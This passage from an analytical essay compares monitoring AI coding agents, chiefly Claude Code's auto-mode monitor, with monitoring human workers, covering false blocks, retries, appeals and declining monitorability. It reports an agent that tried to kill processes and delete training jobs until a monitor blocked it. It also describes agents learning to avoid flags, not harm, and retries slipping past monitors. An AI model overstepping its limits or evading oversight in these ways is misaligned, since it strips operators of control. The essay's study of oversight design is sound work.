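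Operators can also check a verdict on an agent much more thoroughly than one on a worker. Nobody can repeat a worker's shift to check a penalty, but an operator who has kept a copy of the files can often run an agent's blocked command on that copy and see what it would have deleted. The operator can also give the complete record to an updated monitor and compare its decisions with the original ones. Operators can then use the settled cases to test later versions. Some actions are harder to check, such as sending a message to an outside company or changing a database that thousands of people are using. The agent may also choose different steps if the operator reruns the whole task instead of the single command.

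Very low error rates are easier to demonstrate when monitoring AI agents than when monitoring human workers, because agents produce test cases faster. For half of the alerts in the million-action example to be real after one check, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.0009%. To show this by the rule of three, an operator would need about 333,000 harmless actions without a false flag. The operator's agents produce that many in eight hours, whereas an employer with 1,000 workers would need more than a year of shifts.

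However, those 333,000 actions aren't independent. Many agents are copies of the same model, use the same tools and make the same requests, so a monitor that misjudges one agent will probably misjudge the others. If an update caused the monitor to block a harmless command that accounts for 0.5% of all actions, the company's agents would face 5,000 more false blocks a day, bringing the total to six times the usual number. A workplace camera can have a similar fault, but drivers differ in their faces, routes and habits, so the fault is less likely to affect all of them.

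An advantage of shared errors is that one correction can help every copy. Anthropic had the evaluator Apollo Research test auto mode with artificial attacks. It then improved the monitor and had Apollo test it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The operator therefore has to repeat the old tests after an update as well as run new ones.

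A missed violation may do much more harm when the worker is an agent. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing system and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. A monitor stopped it. A warehouse worker with an idle scanner can't do comparable damage in a few seconds. Most of an agent's errors are far less serious, though, so an operator that treats every possible miss as a catastrophe will block a lot of useful work.

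Wrongful penalties weaken workers' incentive to follow the rules. This is mostly not a problem with agents, because blocking an agent doesn't normally change how it behaves in its next task. But if a developer uses the monitor's flags to train the agent, it could learn to avoid flags without avoiding the harmful behaviour. OpenAI lists this among the problems its monitoring has to avoid.

### Who pays for a false block, and what replaces an appeal

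The user is usually affected first, because they have to wait while the agent tries something else. In August Anthropic stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the computing that the monitor uses in Claude Code, but the agent's extra attempt presumably still counts towards the user's allowance. If the user works for a company that deploys agents, the company has to deal with late work and pay any staff who review the alerts. The developer is affected indirectly, through support requests and lost customers.

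The developer, the company and the user can each prevent some of the errors. The developer can retrain the monitor and change its fixed rules. The company can configure auto mode to trust particular storage and internal services, since by default the monitor trusts only the user's current code project. The user can state plainly what the agent may delete. Calabresi's principle is that whoever can most cheaply avoid an accident should pay for it. On that principle, a company that hasn't listed its own servers should bear the cost when the monitor blocks them, and the developer should bear the cost of a fault that affects every customer.

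False blocks can also lead to missed harm if they prompt users to turn the monitor off, like the delivery drivers who covered their cameras with stickers. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks disabled. Those users were avoiding constant approval requests, not false blocks, but a monitor that interrupts too often could also lead users to disable it. Some of the harm would then fall on people who never chose the setting, such as the colleague whose job the agent tried to cancel.

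An agent has no lost wages to recover, so the contest-cost model doesn't apply to it directly. It needs an easy way to continue after a false block. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task, not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false block therefore usually results in a single retry. If a million checked actions produced 4,000 false blocks and each retry cost five cents, the total would be $200. If a person had to spend two minutes on each block instead, the total would be about 133 hours.

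Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the monitor missed 17% of attempts and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The actual figure is probably lower, because real attempts are often similar enough for the monitor to block them all, but retries still need a limit. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops deciding by itself and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the task. An agent left running overnight could lose hours of work because of one misunderstanding, so the operator may want to save the agent's progress and wait for a person instead.

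Asking the user is a reasonable form of appeal because the user knows what the instruction meant. It can work only if requests are rare, because the testers quickly stopped reading them. Some actions need a stricter rule. Auto mode never approves sending code or passwords to an unauthorised outside service, even if the user agrees. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is a deliberate step and makes clear who is responsible.

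Workers need a chance to explain themselves because they often have information the monitor lacks. Anthropic, by contrast, hides its agents' explanations from the monitor so that an agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic showed the monitor the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the monitor did worse on the real cases of overreach. Without them, however, the monitor can't always distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

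Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages as well as the agent's actions. A version that was given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The user's instruction is evidence that the agent didn't produce, and it can clear an innocent action, as a repair log can in a warehouse.

### Detection rates that may not last

A monitor's measured detection rate may soon be out of date. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how advances in AI could weaken oversight. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from later tests that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

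Many monitors read the reasoning that models write down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through this text as they become more intelligent, though they describe their measures as imperfect. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

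An operator could easily fail to notice that its monitor was catching fewer harmful actions. In the million-action example, a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 60% would reduce the daily total from 1,009 alerts to 1,006, and the false discovery rate would barely change. But if the operator planted 100 harmful actions in a test environment, the monitor would catch about 60 instead of 90, and the drop would be obvious. The operator should repeat this test whenever it changes the agent or the monitor, because a new model can behave differently as soon as it is deployed.

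Even a monitor tested in this way will miss some cases. AISI used a monitor to look for models that cheated on its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used examples people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. Likewise, an operator that finds three harmful actions in a month should assume there may have been more.

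Developers have reasons to report good results for their own monitors, so monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators would check whether monitors cover every place where agents run, whether they would detect a serious violation, and whether they can be trusted. Coverage matters as much as accuracy. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions by the agents it covers, but a third of the company's agents run without it, the company catches only about 60% of all harmful actions, assuming the unmonitored agents are as dangerous as the rest.

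An operator that can't establish a reliable detection rate can still limit the harm from a missed detection. It can give the agent a copy of the database to work on, or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.
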